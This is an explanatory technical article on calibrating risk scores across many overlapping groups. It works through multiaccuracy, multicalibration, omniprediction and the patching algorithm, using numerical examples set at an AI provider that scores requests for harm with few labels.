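# Calibrating Risk Predictions Across Many Overlapping Groups with Limited Evaluation Data

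## What it means for a risk score to be right for a group

A predictor is a rule that gives each case a score, which is the probability it assigns to some yes-or-no outcome. Weather services use predictors for rain, lenders use them for loan repayment, and companies that run AI models use them to estimate whether a request is harmful. A single case cannot show whether its score was right, because a request with a score of 0.3 may turn out to be harmful or harmless, and either result is compatible with 0.3. Scores can only be tested on a collection of cases, so calling a score right means that it is right for some collection, usually all the cases together. A score can be right for that collection and still be wrong for every narrower kind of case that its user cares about.

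### Calibration

The usual test comes from weather forecasting. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) calls a forecaster well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days to which he gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. By the same definition, any predictor is calibrated if, for every score v, the outcome occurs at rate v among the cases given that score. On a plot of observed rate against score, a calibrated predictor's curve lies along the diagonal. In an illustration from *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015), the outcome occurs in about 57% of cases scored 0.5, so the curve is above the diagonal there and the score is too low.

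Calibration matters in practice because it lets people add up scores to estimate how many cases will have the outcome. If a calibrated predictor gives 1,000 requests a score of 0.02 and another 100 a score of 0.30, about 20 + 30 = 50 of them should be harmful. The average score over a population therefore equals the base rate, the share of cases in which the outcome occurs. Someone forecasting the number of harmful requests next month needs this property more than a confident verdict on each request.

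Real scores take many values, few of them more than once, so a check has to pool cases into bins. A bin is the set of cases that receive the same, or nearly the same, score. The standard summary of the errors across bins is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which Pakdaman Naeini and his co-authors computed with ten bins:

ECE = Σᵢ P(i) · |oᵢ − eᵢ|

Here P(i) is the share of all cases that fall in bin i, oᵢ is the outcome rate in that bin, and eᵢ is the average score in it. Theoretical work often skips the binning and sums over each value the predictor can output, as *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) does. The two versions agree when every bin holds a single value.

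Take 1,000 labelled requests (the numbers are invented) in three bins:

| Bin | Requests | Average score | Harmful | Observed rate | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 0.01 | 18 | 0.02 | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 |
| Middle | 80 | 0.20 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004 |
| High | 20 | 0.80 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004 |

The ECE is 0.017. The scores predict 41 harmful requests out of 1,000 and there are 42, so comparing only the totals would show almost no error, even though every bin is off. The ECE includes each bin's error but weights it by the bin's share of requests. As a result, the 20-point overestimate in the high bin, where a company would block requests, adds no more to the ECE than the 5-point overestimate in the middle bin.

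### A calibrated score can be useless

Suppose 2% of requests are harmful and a predictor gives every request a score of 0.02. All the requests fall into one bin, where the observed rate is 2%, so the ECE is zero. But the predictor is no help in deciding which requests to block. Dawid similarly observed that a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain is well calibrated, but that this alone does not make his forecasts good.

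A predictor can also separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If it gives 0.6 to every harmful request and 0.4 to every harmless one, each score is off by 0.4, so the ECE is 0.4. In a simulation, Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues trained a classifier that was right 99% of the time but had an ECE of 0.14. Their method of adjusting its scores reduced the ECE to 0.00 and left the accuracy at 99%.

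Both kinds of case occur in content moderation. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave language models items from seven safety benchmarks and asked each model whether to flag the item. The ECE in this study compares a model's confidence in its own verdict with how often the verdict is correct, so it is closely related to the ECE of a harm score. It ranged from 0.127 to 0.368 among the five ranked models. The model with the lowest ECE, OLMo-2-7B, missed 54% of the harmful items, the most of the five. Hu also cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 by adjusting a single number per model, which changed no verdict. Guard models, which developers train specifically to classify requests and responses, can have the opposite weakness. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers, but their confidence estimates were less reliable than their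 accuracy would suggest.

### The setting: a provider with few labels

A provider here is a company that serves an AI model to users and scores each incoming request for harm. A program produces the scores, but labels take more work because someone has to read each request and decide under a written rule whether it counts as harmful. The provider therefore has labels for only a small part of its traffic, and some of its labels may come from tests instead.

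Red-team data are labelled attempts by people or programs told to draw harmful behaviour from a model. *Artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system.

The harmful-request rate is the share of requests in a stated population that are harmful under a stated labelling rule. This base rate of harm depends on both the population and the rule.

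The attack success rate is the share of red-team attempts that draw a harmful response from the model. It differs from the harmful-request rate, which describes what users ask for.

Published base rates differ enormously, mostly because they measure different things, so none of them can be singled out as the true rate of harm in AI use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the share of messages with explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thinking or intent at about 0.05%. It also reported that 0.15% of users active in a given week met a narrower criterion, which required explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. ToxicChat, a set of real prompts from a public chatbot demonstration, is roughly 7% toxic according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. About half the items in Hu's benchmark are harmful because Hu balanced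 them that way.

The closest thing to a routine measurement of such a rate comes from social media. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates the daily share of views that go to content violating a given policy. They note that violations are often rare and human labels are costly, and each problem makes the other worse. If the rate is 0.05%, a provider that labels 10,000 random messages should expect to find five positive ones.

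Attack success rates depend on other choices. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) lists among them the judge that decides what counts as success, the mix of harmful goals that attackers pursue, and the way testers combine repeated attempts. How testers combine attempts can have the largest effect. If an attack works one time in ten and the tries are independent, at least one of ten tries succeeds 65% of the time, so the same model and attack yield a rate of 10% or 65% depending on whether the tester counts individual tries or sets of ten. Providers still want to know before release how often problems will occur in ordinary use, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents simulated use as an addition to red-teaming to estimate this.

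### Right on every attribute, wrong on every combination

A group is a subpopulation defined by features of the case, such as the language of a request. Imagine that a provider records two features: whether a request is in English or another language, and whether it arrives through the chat product or through the API, the interface by which other companies' software sends requests. A quarter of the traffic falls in each combination. The predictor gives every request a score of 0.10, and the true rates of harm are these:

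| | Chat | API | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Other language | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Both languages | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The score is calibrated overall and on English requests, requests in other languages, chat and the API, because 10% of requests are harmful overall and in each of those four groups. Yet no combination of language and channel has a rate of 10%. In each group defined by one attribute, the score is five points too high for half the requests and five points too low for the other half, so the errors cancel. A cell is the set of cases in one group that fall in one bin. There is only one bin here, so each combination of language and channel is a cell, and the score is wrong in all four.

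Even a reasonably designed predictor can produce this result. In this population, neither language nor channel alone predicts harm, so a simple statistical model that gives each feature its own separate effect would assign every request a risk of 0.10. A provider who then checked the scores by language and by channel separately would find nothing to fix. The error matters when someone uses the score for one combination of language and channel. A team staffing the review of English API traffic would expect 100 harmful requests in every 1,000 and get 150, while the team for English chat would also expect 100 and get 50.

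The pattern is borrowed from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* by Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), who were concerned with discrimination. Their example is a classifier that accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else. In a population split evenly by race and gender, it accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so it looks fair on either attribute alone, even though it rejects every black woman. They found similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data.

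### Why the groups overlap and soon outrun any list

Dividing the traffic into non-overlapping groups and calibrating each one works well with two features, where four groups with scores of 0.05 and 0.15 solve the problem, but the groups that people ask about overlap. A single request can be in Spanish, come through the API, contain computer code and belong to a new account, and the teams responsible for language quality, API customers, cybersecurity and fraud will each want the score to be right for their own group. Pinterest's system reports rates by the part of the product where a view occurred, by the viewer's country and by the age of the content, and every view belongs to a segment of each kind. The harms also overlap, and OpenAI notes that some users and messages show signs of more than one type of risk.

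When groups overlap, correcting the scores for one group also changes the average score for others. If the provider raises the score of English API requests from 0.10 to the correct 0.15 and changes nothing else, the average score over all English requests becomes 0.125, against a true rate of 0.10, so English requests now fail a check they passed before the correction.

The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of features. If a group can fix each feature's value or leave it open, two yes-or-no features define nine groups: everyone, four groups defined by one feature, and four defined by both. Ten features define 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups, of which 1,024 fix every feature. A provider with 400 labelled requests would have, on average, less than half a label for each of these 1,024 groups. Even in the two-feature example, with 100 labels for each combination, chance would typically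 move the observed rates by two to four points, which is not far below the five-point error the provider is looking for.

This arithmetic slightly overstates the difficulty. Kearns and colleagues point out that the data needed to estimate averages for 2ᵈ groups, where d is the number of attributes, grows only in proportion to d, and they regard searching through the groups as the harder problem. Their observation helps most with large groups, because even a gross error on a group that makes up one request in a thousand barely changes an average over all traffic.

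The groups must be limited, because no imperfect predictor could pass on all of them. For example, a score fails by construction on the group of requests that had low scores and turned out to be harmful. Dawid had faced the same problem in forecasting rain. His theory allowed a checker to compare forecasts with outcomes on almost any selection of days, as long as the checker chose each day using only what was known the day before. Such checks can still be demanding. A forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain passes on the full record, but if rain tends to follow rain, he fails on the days after a wet one.

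Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, argued that earlier research was too coarse because it asked for calibration only on a few large, often disjoint groups. A lender could assign every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repayment, be perfectly calibrated on that community, and still hurt the members who were well able to repay. Requiring calibration on every possible subset would amount to requiring perfect predictions, which a small sample of labelled cases cannot support. So they asked for calibration on every group in a family fixed in advance, where a simple computation on a case's features decides whether it belongs to a group. They named this requirement multicalibration, and later work on overlapping groups takes it up. One family they suggest consists of all conjunctions of four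 attributes, which gives about 3.7 million overlapping groups when there are 50 yes-or-no features.

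## The requirements, from group averages to multicalibration

A family of groups determines where a score has to be right, but a score can be right for a group in several senses. The weakest concerns only the group's average. The strongest concerns every bin within every group, and the group used as the test can differ from bin to bin.

Each case has features X, a score p(X), and an outcome Y, which is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. E[...] is the average over all cases in the population. An auditor g is a function of the features. If it represents a group, g(X) is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, so E[g(X) · (p(X) − Y)] is the sum of the members' score errors divided by the size of the whole population.

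### Right on average in every group

Multiaccuracy requires the average score to equal the average outcome in every group, up to a tolerance ε:

|E[g(X) · (p(X) − Y)]| ≤ ε for every group g

This is fairly easy to achieve. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Low-Degree Multicalibration* that it is enough to fit a model that adds up one effect per group, with the effects chosen to minimize squared or logistic loss. This is why the additive model of language and channel in the previous section passed its checks.

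Multiaccuracy permits any errors that cancel within a group. For example, in a group of 200 requests, 100 might score 0.05 but have a true harm rate of 0.15, while the other 100 score 0.15 but have a true rate of 0.05. The scores predict 5 + 15 = 20 harmful requests and there are 15 + 5 = 20, so the multiaccuracy error is zero. But every score is off by 10 percentage points, and the requests with the higher score are less likely to be harmful. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which every member of a group has a true probability of one half, but the predictor assigns 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest.

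### Adding calibration over all cases

If those 200 requests were the whole population, an ordinary calibration check would catch the problem. In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) study the requirement that combines multiaccuracy with overall calibration. Its error is the larger of the multiaccuracy error and the ECE over all cases, so a predictor passes only if both are small.

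Calibrated multiaccuracy still permits errors inside a group if other cases in the same bin offset them. Suppose the 200 requests belong to a population of 1,000:

| | Scored 0.05 | Of these, harmful | Scored 0.15 | Of these, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 100 | 15 (15%) | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| Other requests | 400 | 10 (2.5%) | 400 | 70 (17.5%) |
| All requests | 500 | 25 (5%) | 500 | 75 (15%) |

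Overall, both scores match the observed rates exactly. The average score also matches the observed rate in the group and among the other requests, at 10% each. The calibrated multiaccuracy error is therefore zero, even though the scores in the group are as wrong as before. There are four times as many other requests, so an error of 2.5 points among them offsets an error of 10 points in the group.

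### Weighting errors by the score

Gopalan, Kim and their co-authors built a ladder of requirements between multiaccuracy and multicalibration by multiplying each error by a weight that depends on the score:

|E[g(X) · w(p(X)) · (p(X) − Y)]| ≤ ε for every group g and every weight function w in a chosen set

If the only weight is w = 1, this is multiaccuracy. Degree-k multicalibration also allows powers of the score up to k − 1, so degree 2 adds the weight w = p(X). An overestimate at a high score then counts for more than an underestimate of the same size at a low score, so the two no longer cancel. In the group above, the scores underestimate the number of harmful requests by 10 at 0.05 and overestimate it by 10 at 0.15. The weighted total is −0.05 × 10 + 0.15 × 10 = 1, or 0.001 when divided by 1,000 requests.

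Even the degree-2 condition is useful. If it holds exactly, the average of p · p* within each group equals the average of p², where p* is a case's true rate. Scores therefore cannot vary more within a group than the true rates do, and they cannot be negatively correlated with outcomes there. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* describes the limit on variation as a protection against overconfidence. This limit rules out a predictor that gives some people 1 and others 0 when they all have a probability of one half.

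Degree 2 still misses some errors. Suppose a group divides equally among the scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the true rates are 0.14, 0.12 and 0.34. The errors cancel, both on their own and when multiplied by the score, because 0.1 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0. The group therefore satisfies degree 2 exactly, although requests scored 0.2 are safer than requests scored 0.1. Degree 3 rules out this pattern. With more distinct scores, more complicated patterns of error can cancel, and excluding them all requires a higher degree.

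Tolerances at different levels of the ladder are not comparable. The 1,000 requests in the table fail degree 2 if the tolerance is zero, but their error of 0.001 would easily pass with a tolerance of 0.01. Low scores make the weights small, so a provider whose scores are mostly near zero would need a much stricter tolerance for degree 2 than for multiaccuracy.

### Right in every bin of every group

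Multicalibration checks each cell separately. Write 1{p(X) = v} for a function that is 1 if the case has score v and 0 otherwise. The requirement is

max over g of Σᵥ |E[g(X) · 1{p(X) = v} · (p(X) − Y)]| ≤ ε

Each term is the bias of one cell, meaning the cell's share of all cases times the gap between the score and the observed rate. The sum adds the absolute values of these terms, so an overestimate in one bin cannot cancel an underestimate in another. In the table, each of the group's two cells holds 10% of requests and is off by 10 points, which gives an error of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The other requests also have an error of 0.02, since each of their two cells holds 40% of requests and is off by 2.5 points.

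Papers differ in how they code groups. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) uses auditors that are +1 on a group and −1 outside it. With this coding, the error in the table is 0.04, because the group's bias and the bias on the other requests have opposite signs, so their sizes add.

A multicalibrated score can still be coarse. The true rates satisfy multicalibration for any family of groups, but a score that gives the same value to cases with very different rates can also satisfy it if no group in the family separates those cases. The lender's single score for a whole community in the previous section was coarse in this way.

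A subtler weakness is that each bin may be wrong for a different group. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023), in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, define swap multicalibration to exclude this. It moves the maximum inside the sum, so that the auditor can be a different one for each bin:

Σᵥ max over g of |E[g(X) · 1{p(X) = v} · (p(X) − Y)]| ≤ ε

Swap error can be much larger than multicalibration error, as in this example adapted from Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023), *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*. Suppose there are 10,000 cases in 100 rows of 100. In row k, only the first k cases have the outcome, and every case scores k/100, the correct rate for the row. Group k consists of those first k cases. All its members have the outcome, so every group except the last is scored too low. The multicalibration error is still only 0.0025,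 from group 50, because each group is small and lies in a single bin. The swap error, which adds up the error of the worst group in every bin, is about 0.17. At most scores there is a group that the score misrepresents, even though no single group has a large multicalibration error.

In practice, multicalibration and swap multicalibration are closer than this suggests. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold show that the original multicalibration algorithm already produces swap-multicalibrated predictors, and that rounding any multicalibrated predictor's scores to a coarser grid gives swap multicalibration with a larger error. Rounding the 100 scores in the example to ten leaves only ten bins in which to pick a worst group, and the swap error for these groups falls to about 0.02. The general guarantee is weaker. For a closely related measure, Dwork, Lin and colleagues prove that suitable rounding turns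 an ordinary error of ε² into a swap-type error of at most 4ε, so 0.0001 could become as much as 0.04.

The following implications hold for a fixed family that includes the group of all cases. Swap multicalibration implies multicalibration, because the largest sum for one group cannot exceed the sum of the largest terms. Multicalibration implies both calibrated multiaccuracy and every degree of low-degree multicalibration, and each of these implies multiaccuracy. Neither calibrated multiaccuracy nor degree-2 multicalibration implies the other. The 1,000 requests in the table satisfy calibrated multiaccuracy exactly but not degree 2. The scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 satisfy degree 2 exactly, but they would not be calibrated if that group were the whole population. The weaker requirements are useful mainly because they can need fewer labelled examples.

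### How to add up the errors

A tolerance of 0.01 is strict under some error measures and lenient under others. Most recent work on sample sizes uses the summed absolute bias from the definition of multicalibration above, and "multicalibration error" without qualification means that measure. There are three common alternatives.

The worst-cell error is the largest bias of any single cell. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues warned that a predictor can keep this error small by spreading its errors over many tiny cells. If a predictor uses 1,000 scores, each for 0.1% of cases, and every score is too high by 0.5, the worst-cell error is 0.0005 while the summed error is 0.5. To prevent this, they measured each cell's error relative to the cell's size.

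A bound on the worst-cell error implies a bound on the summed error if the number of bins is limited. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that with m bins, the summed error is at most m times the worst-cell error, plus a term of order 1/m from rounding scores to the bin centres. Reducing the summed error to the order of 0.01 therefore takes about 100 bins, each with a bias of at most about 0.0001.

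The squared error squares the group's average bias in each bin, then averages the squares, weighting each bin by its share of cases. Squaring gives large biases more influence. The summed error is at most the square root of the squared error, so a squared error of 0.0001 guarantees a summed error of at most 0.01.

The conditional error is the average size of the bias among the group's members. It equals the summed error divided by the group's share of all cases, and it is the closest measure to what a team responsible for one group would want to know.

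The measures rank two groups differently. One is the group from the table, with 20% of requests and scores that are off by 10 points. The other has 0.5% of requests, all scored 0.05, although 55% are harmful. As before, each bin contains half of all requests.

| Measure | Group with 20% of requests, off by 0.10 | Group with 0.5% of requests, off by 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst cell | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
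| Summed absolute bias | 0.02 | 0.0025 |
| Squared bias | 0.0004 | 0.0000125 |
| Conditional on the group | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With a limit of 0.01 on the summed error, the large group fails and the small one passes, even though the small group's scores are off by five times as much. A score can be off by at most 1, so a group's summed error can't exceed its share of requests. Any group with less than 1% of requests therefore meets the limit, however wrong its scores are. This matters most when the harm is rare and concentrated in a small group.

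Changing to the conditional error does not solve the problem, because guarantees in that form exclude small groups by definition. The original definition of multicalibration allows arbitrary errors on a fraction α of each group, and the algorithms that achieve it assume that every group has some minimum size. Converting from one form to the other also makes the guarantee much weaker. Dwork, Lin and their co-authors use an argument that converts a summed error of 0.001 into a conditional guarantee of 0.1, which covers only groups with at least 10% of cases and leaves out up to a tenth of each group.

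### Outcomes that the auditors cannot tell apart

The case for multicalibration does not rest only on the accuracy of individual cells. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, showed that it is equivalent to a different-looking requirement. They imagine a medical board that is auditing a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives patients' files, and each file contains an outcome. Either the outcomes are real, or a computer has simulated them by drawing each one at random with the probability that the program gave the patient. The program passes if no test A in a fixed family can tell the two situations apart by more than ε:

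|Pr[A accepts a file with a real outcome] − Pr[A accepts a file with a simulated outcome]| ≤ ε

The resulting requirement on the program depends on what the board can see. It corresponds to multiaccuracy if the files contain only features and outcomes, and to multicalibration if they also contain the program's scores. In each case, the family of tests is closely related to the family of groups but not identical to it, and the tolerances differ somewhat.

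The 1,000 requests show why access to the scores matters. In the group, simulation would produce on average 5 harmful requests at a score of 0.05 and 15 at a score of 0.15. The total of 20 matches the real total, so an auditor who counts harmful requests in the group without seeing scores finds no difference. An auditor who sees the scores can count just the group's harmful requests with a score of 0.05. These make up 1.5% of all requests in reality and 0.5% on average in simulation. The difference, 0.01, is the bias of that cell.

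Dwork, Kim and their co-authors also define two stronger levels, one where auditors can ask for the program's score on cases they choose and one where they can read its code. Predictors that pass at these levels can be much more complex, and some of the added complexity is unavoidable under standard assumptions in complexity theory. They see this as a scientific reason to let auditors of risk scores query the program, since historical predictions alone support only weaker tests.

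Indistinguishability is relative to a family of tests, so it does not show that the scores are the true probabilities. Suppose half of all people are certain to have an outcome and the other half are certain not to, but no efficient computation on the available features can tell the two groups apart. A score of 0.5 for everyone would then pass every efficient test, even though each person's true probability is 0 or 1.

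### One score for many costs

The second benefit is that teams with different costs can use the same scores to make decisions, provided that the scores are reliable enough for those decisions. Suppose a review team pays $2 to check a request and loses $20 for each harmful request it misses, and a review always catches harm. Leaving a request with score p unchecked costs 20p dollars on average, so the team should review every request with a score above 2/20 = 0.10. For a team that loses $200 for each miss, the threshold is 2/200 = 0.01.

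Omniprediction makes this precise. A loss function ℓ gives the cost of each decision for each outcome, and a score together with a loss function determines the decision that would be cheapest if the score were the true probability. Call that decision d(p(X)). A predictor is an omnipredictor for a family of loss functions and a class of rival decision rules c if

E[ℓ(Y, d(p(X)))] ≤ E[ℓ(Y, c(X))] + ε for every ℓ in the family and every rival c

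A single set of scores thus competes with the best rule in the class for each loss function, whereas the conventional approach would train a separate model for each one. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) explains that the user can choose the loss function after training. *Omnipredictors* (2021) introduced the idea and derived it from multicalibration for all loss functions that are convex and do not change too steeply. The derivation depends on how the errors are added up. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) notes that bounds on omniprediction come from summed errors, so earlier algorithms with worst-cell guarantees gave poorer results.

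Full multicalibration turned out to be more than omniprediction needs. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) showed that calibrated multiaccuracy is enough, if the multiaccuracy part covers auditors derived from the rival rules and the loss functions. Dwork, Lin and colleagues give a short proof, which again compares real outcomes with outcomes simulated from the scores:

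1. Decisions that depend only on the score cost the same on real and simulated outcomes, because the predictor is calibrated.
2. On simulated outcomes the score is the true probability, so the decision d(p(X)) costs no more than any rival's decision.
3. Each rival rule costs the same on simulated and real outcomes, because the predictor is multiaccurate.

If the calibration error is ε₁, the multiaccuracy error is ε₂ and losses lie between 0 and 1, decisions based on the score incur at most ε₁ + ε₂ more loss than the best rival. The first step fails without calibration, and Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, found that multiaccuracy alone is a rather weak basis for learning. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves a partial converse, that calibrated multiaccuracy is equivalent in power to loss outcome indistinguishability.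 This condition is stronger than omniprediction and applies the comparison of real and simulated outcomes to tests built from the losses.

The table shows both what calibrated multiaccuracy achieves and its limits. With a threshold of 0.10, the team reviews the 500 requests that score 0.15, which costs $1,000, and misses 25 harmful ones, which costs $500, for a total of $1,500. Reviewing everything, nothing, only the group, or only the other requests would each cost $2,000. Using the scores therefore costs less than any rule that depends on group membership alone, as the theorem guarantees.

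Within the group, however, the team would do better to ignore the scores. It spends $200 reviewing the 100 requests that score 0.15 and loses $300 on the 15 harmful requests among those that score 0.05, which totals $500. Reviewing every request in the group would cost $400, and so would reviewing none. An exactly multicalibrated predictor cannot have this defect, because its scores are calibrated within the group, so the threshold gives the cheaper decision in each cell. This gives a team responsible for one language or one API customer a reason to ask for multicalibration, even if calibrated multiaccuracy would serve the provider as a whole. Omniprediction applied group by group is called panprediction, and *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) treats it alongside the other two goals.

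The right tolerance also depends on the costs. The bound assumes losses between 0 and 1, so converting it to dollars means multiplying it by the largest possible loss. If ε₁ + ε₂ is 0.01 and a miss costs $20, decisions based on the score may cost up to $0.20 more per request than the best rival rule. If a miss costs $200, the margin is $2 per request, which is as much as it costs to review every request.

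## Correcting a score one cell at a time

A provider can correct scores that fail multicalibration without retraining the model. Ordinary calibration takes a single pass. Histogram binning, a standard method, replaces the scores in each bin with the bin's observed rate, and these corrections cannot conflict because each request is in only one bin. But a request can be in many groups, and the correction for one group may raise its score while the correction for another lowers it.

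Suppose group A contains all requests with computer code in them and group B contains all requests from new accounts. Three kinds of request are equally common, and all of them score 0.10 (the numbers are invented):

| Kind of request | True rate of harm | Score from recalibrating A | Score from recalibrating B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.20 | 0.15 | – |
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| B only | 0.00 | – | 0.05 |

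The rate of harm is 15% in group A and 5% in group B. Recalibrating the groups separately gives requests that belong to both groups two scores, 0.15 and 0.05. Both are wrong, because the correct score for these requests is the original 0.10.

### The patching loop

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid the conflict by making the corrections in sequence, so that each one starts from the scores that the last one left behind. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, call a version of this algorithm iterative grouped histogram binning, or IGHB. It repeatedly finds the cell with the largest error and moves the scores in it to the observed rate. The error measure combines the cell's mass μ, which is its share of all cases, with its gap b, which is the observed rate minus the score. In pseudocode:

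```
input: labelled cases, starting scores, groups, grid of allowed scores, tolerance τ

round every score to the nearest value on the grid
repeat:
    for every group g and every score v on the grid:
        μ = share of all cases that are in g and have score v
        r = observed rate of the outcome among those cases
        gain = μ · (r − v)²
    choose the g and v with the largest gain
    if that gain is below τ: stop
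    give every case in g with score v the new score r, rounded to the grid
```

Each correction is called a patch. Detommaso and colleagues apply the tolerance to the total gain of a group's cells instead of to a single cell. This changes what the tolerance means but not how the loop works.

In the example, four patches are enough to reach the true rates, assuming that there are enough labels for observed rates to match true ones:

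| Patch | Cell | Mass | New score | Gain | Scores afterwards (A only, A and B, B only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A at 0.10 | 2/3 | 0.15 | 0.00167 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.10 |
| 2 | B at 0.10 | 1/3 | 0.00 | 0.00333 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.00 |
| 3 | B at 0.15 | 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.00083 | 0.15, 0.10, 0.00 |
| 4 | A at 0.15 | 1/3 | 0.20 | 0.00083 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.00 |

Patch 1 makes the shared requests' score less accurate, raising it from the correct 0.10 to 0.15. But it also moves them out of group B's bin at 0.10. Only the requests in B alone remain in that cell, so patch 2 can correct them to zero. The shared requests are then the only members of B with a score of 0.15, so patch 3 can correct them without changing any other scores. That leaves the requests in A alone as A's only members at 0.15, and patch 4 can correct those. The loop can thus separate kinds of request that no single group separates,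 because earlier patches have given them different scores.

With a looser tolerance of τ = 0.001, the loop stops after patch 2, when the shared requests still score 0.15. Group A's summed error is then zero because its two errors at 0.15 cancel, but group B's is 1/3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.017.

The finished predictor is the starting scores plus the ordered list of patches. To score a new request, the provider goes through the list and applies each patch whose group includes the request and whose score matches the request's current score. A new request in both groups starts at 0.10, goes to 0.15 at patch 1 and returns to 0.10 at patch 3. The predictor's size depends on the number of patches, not the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use this to prove that a multicalibrated predictor need not be much more complex than the rules that define the groups, even when there are very many groups.

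Patching reaches the true rates here only because the two groups and their overlap isolate each kind of request. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives small examples in which patching does not reach them. A case that belongs to no group keeps its starting score, even if that score is wrong. Errors can also cancel within a cell, as they did when every combination of language and channel scored 0.10. The loop then has nothing to patch until the provider adds a group that separates the cases.

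### Why the loop stops

Patches can undo each other's work, as patches 1 and 3 did for the shared requests, so the loop might conceivably go on forever. The proof that it stops uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between score and outcome, E[(p(X) − Y)²]. Lower is better. Consider a cell with score v and observed rate r. The average squared difference among its cases is

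before the patch: (v − r)² + r(1 − r)

after the patch: r(1 − r)

The term r(1 − r) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome that occurs at rate r, and no single score for the whole cell can remove it. The patch removes the other term, b². Scores outside the cell do not change, so the Brier score over all cases falls by μb², which is the gain in the pseudocode. The Brier score starts at 1 or less and cannot go below 0, so if every patch lowers it by at least τ, there can be at most 1/τ patches.

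In the example, the Brier score falls from 0.0900 to 0.0833. This fall of 0.00667 is the sum of the four gains, and the remaining 0.0833 comes from the randomness of the outcomes. With τ = 0.0008, the general bound allows 1,250 patches. But the score could fall by only 0.00667, so at most 8 patches were possible (0.00667/0.0008, rounded down), and the loop needed 4. The bound is also smaller when the outcome is rare. If 2% of requests are harmful and every request starts with a score of 0.02, the initial Brier score is 0.0196, so at most 0.0196/τ patches are possible.

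This argument leaves out the rounding in the pseudocode. Without rounding, a patch can create a score that no case had before. The cells then become smaller, and the gains shrink with them. Roth's draft textbook *Uncertain* shows that the loop would still finish, but it might need a great many patches. Rounding keeps the number of possible scores fixed but slightly reduces accuracy. If the grid values are 1/m apart, rounding moves a new score by at most 1/(2m), which reduces the gain by at most μ/(4m²). The grid therefore has to be fine enough that this loss is well below τ.

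Roth requires the gains of each group's cells to add up to at most α, also spaces the grid values α apart, and proves that the loop then ends within 4/α² patches. If the gains add up to at most α, the summed error is at most √α. Guaranteeing a summed error of at most 0.1 therefore requires an α of 0.01, which gives a bound of 40,000 patches. Lowering the guaranteed error to 0.01 requires an α of 0.0001 and raises the bound to 400 million. These are worst cases, but the bound grows quickly as the tolerance tightens.

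Every patch lowers the Brier score, apart from rounding, so a provider does not have to give up accuracy to get multicalibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that if a provider already has a good model and adds that model's bins to the family of groups, the multicalibrated scores are at most slightly less accurate than the model's, and they are more accurate wherever the two differ greatly. These results assume that the loop uses the true rate in each cell.

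### When there are too many groups to list

The loop checks every group at every score before each patch. The family of four-attribute conjunctions mentioned earlier has about 3.7 million groups, so with 100 possible scores each check covers up to 370 million cells, which a computer can manage. But if groups are defined by fixing or leaving open each of 50 yes-or-no features, there are 3⁵⁰ groups, or about 7 × 10²³, which is too many to check one by one.

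The alternative is to treat the search as a learning problem. Each request with a score of 0.10 gets a residual, which is its outcome minus its score. The residual is 0.9 for a harmful request and −0.1 for a harmless one. If a group contains 200 of these requests and 30 are harmful, their residuals add up to 30 × 0.9 − 170 × 0.1 = 10, the number of harmful requests beyond the 20 that the scores predict. The goal is to find the group with the largest total.

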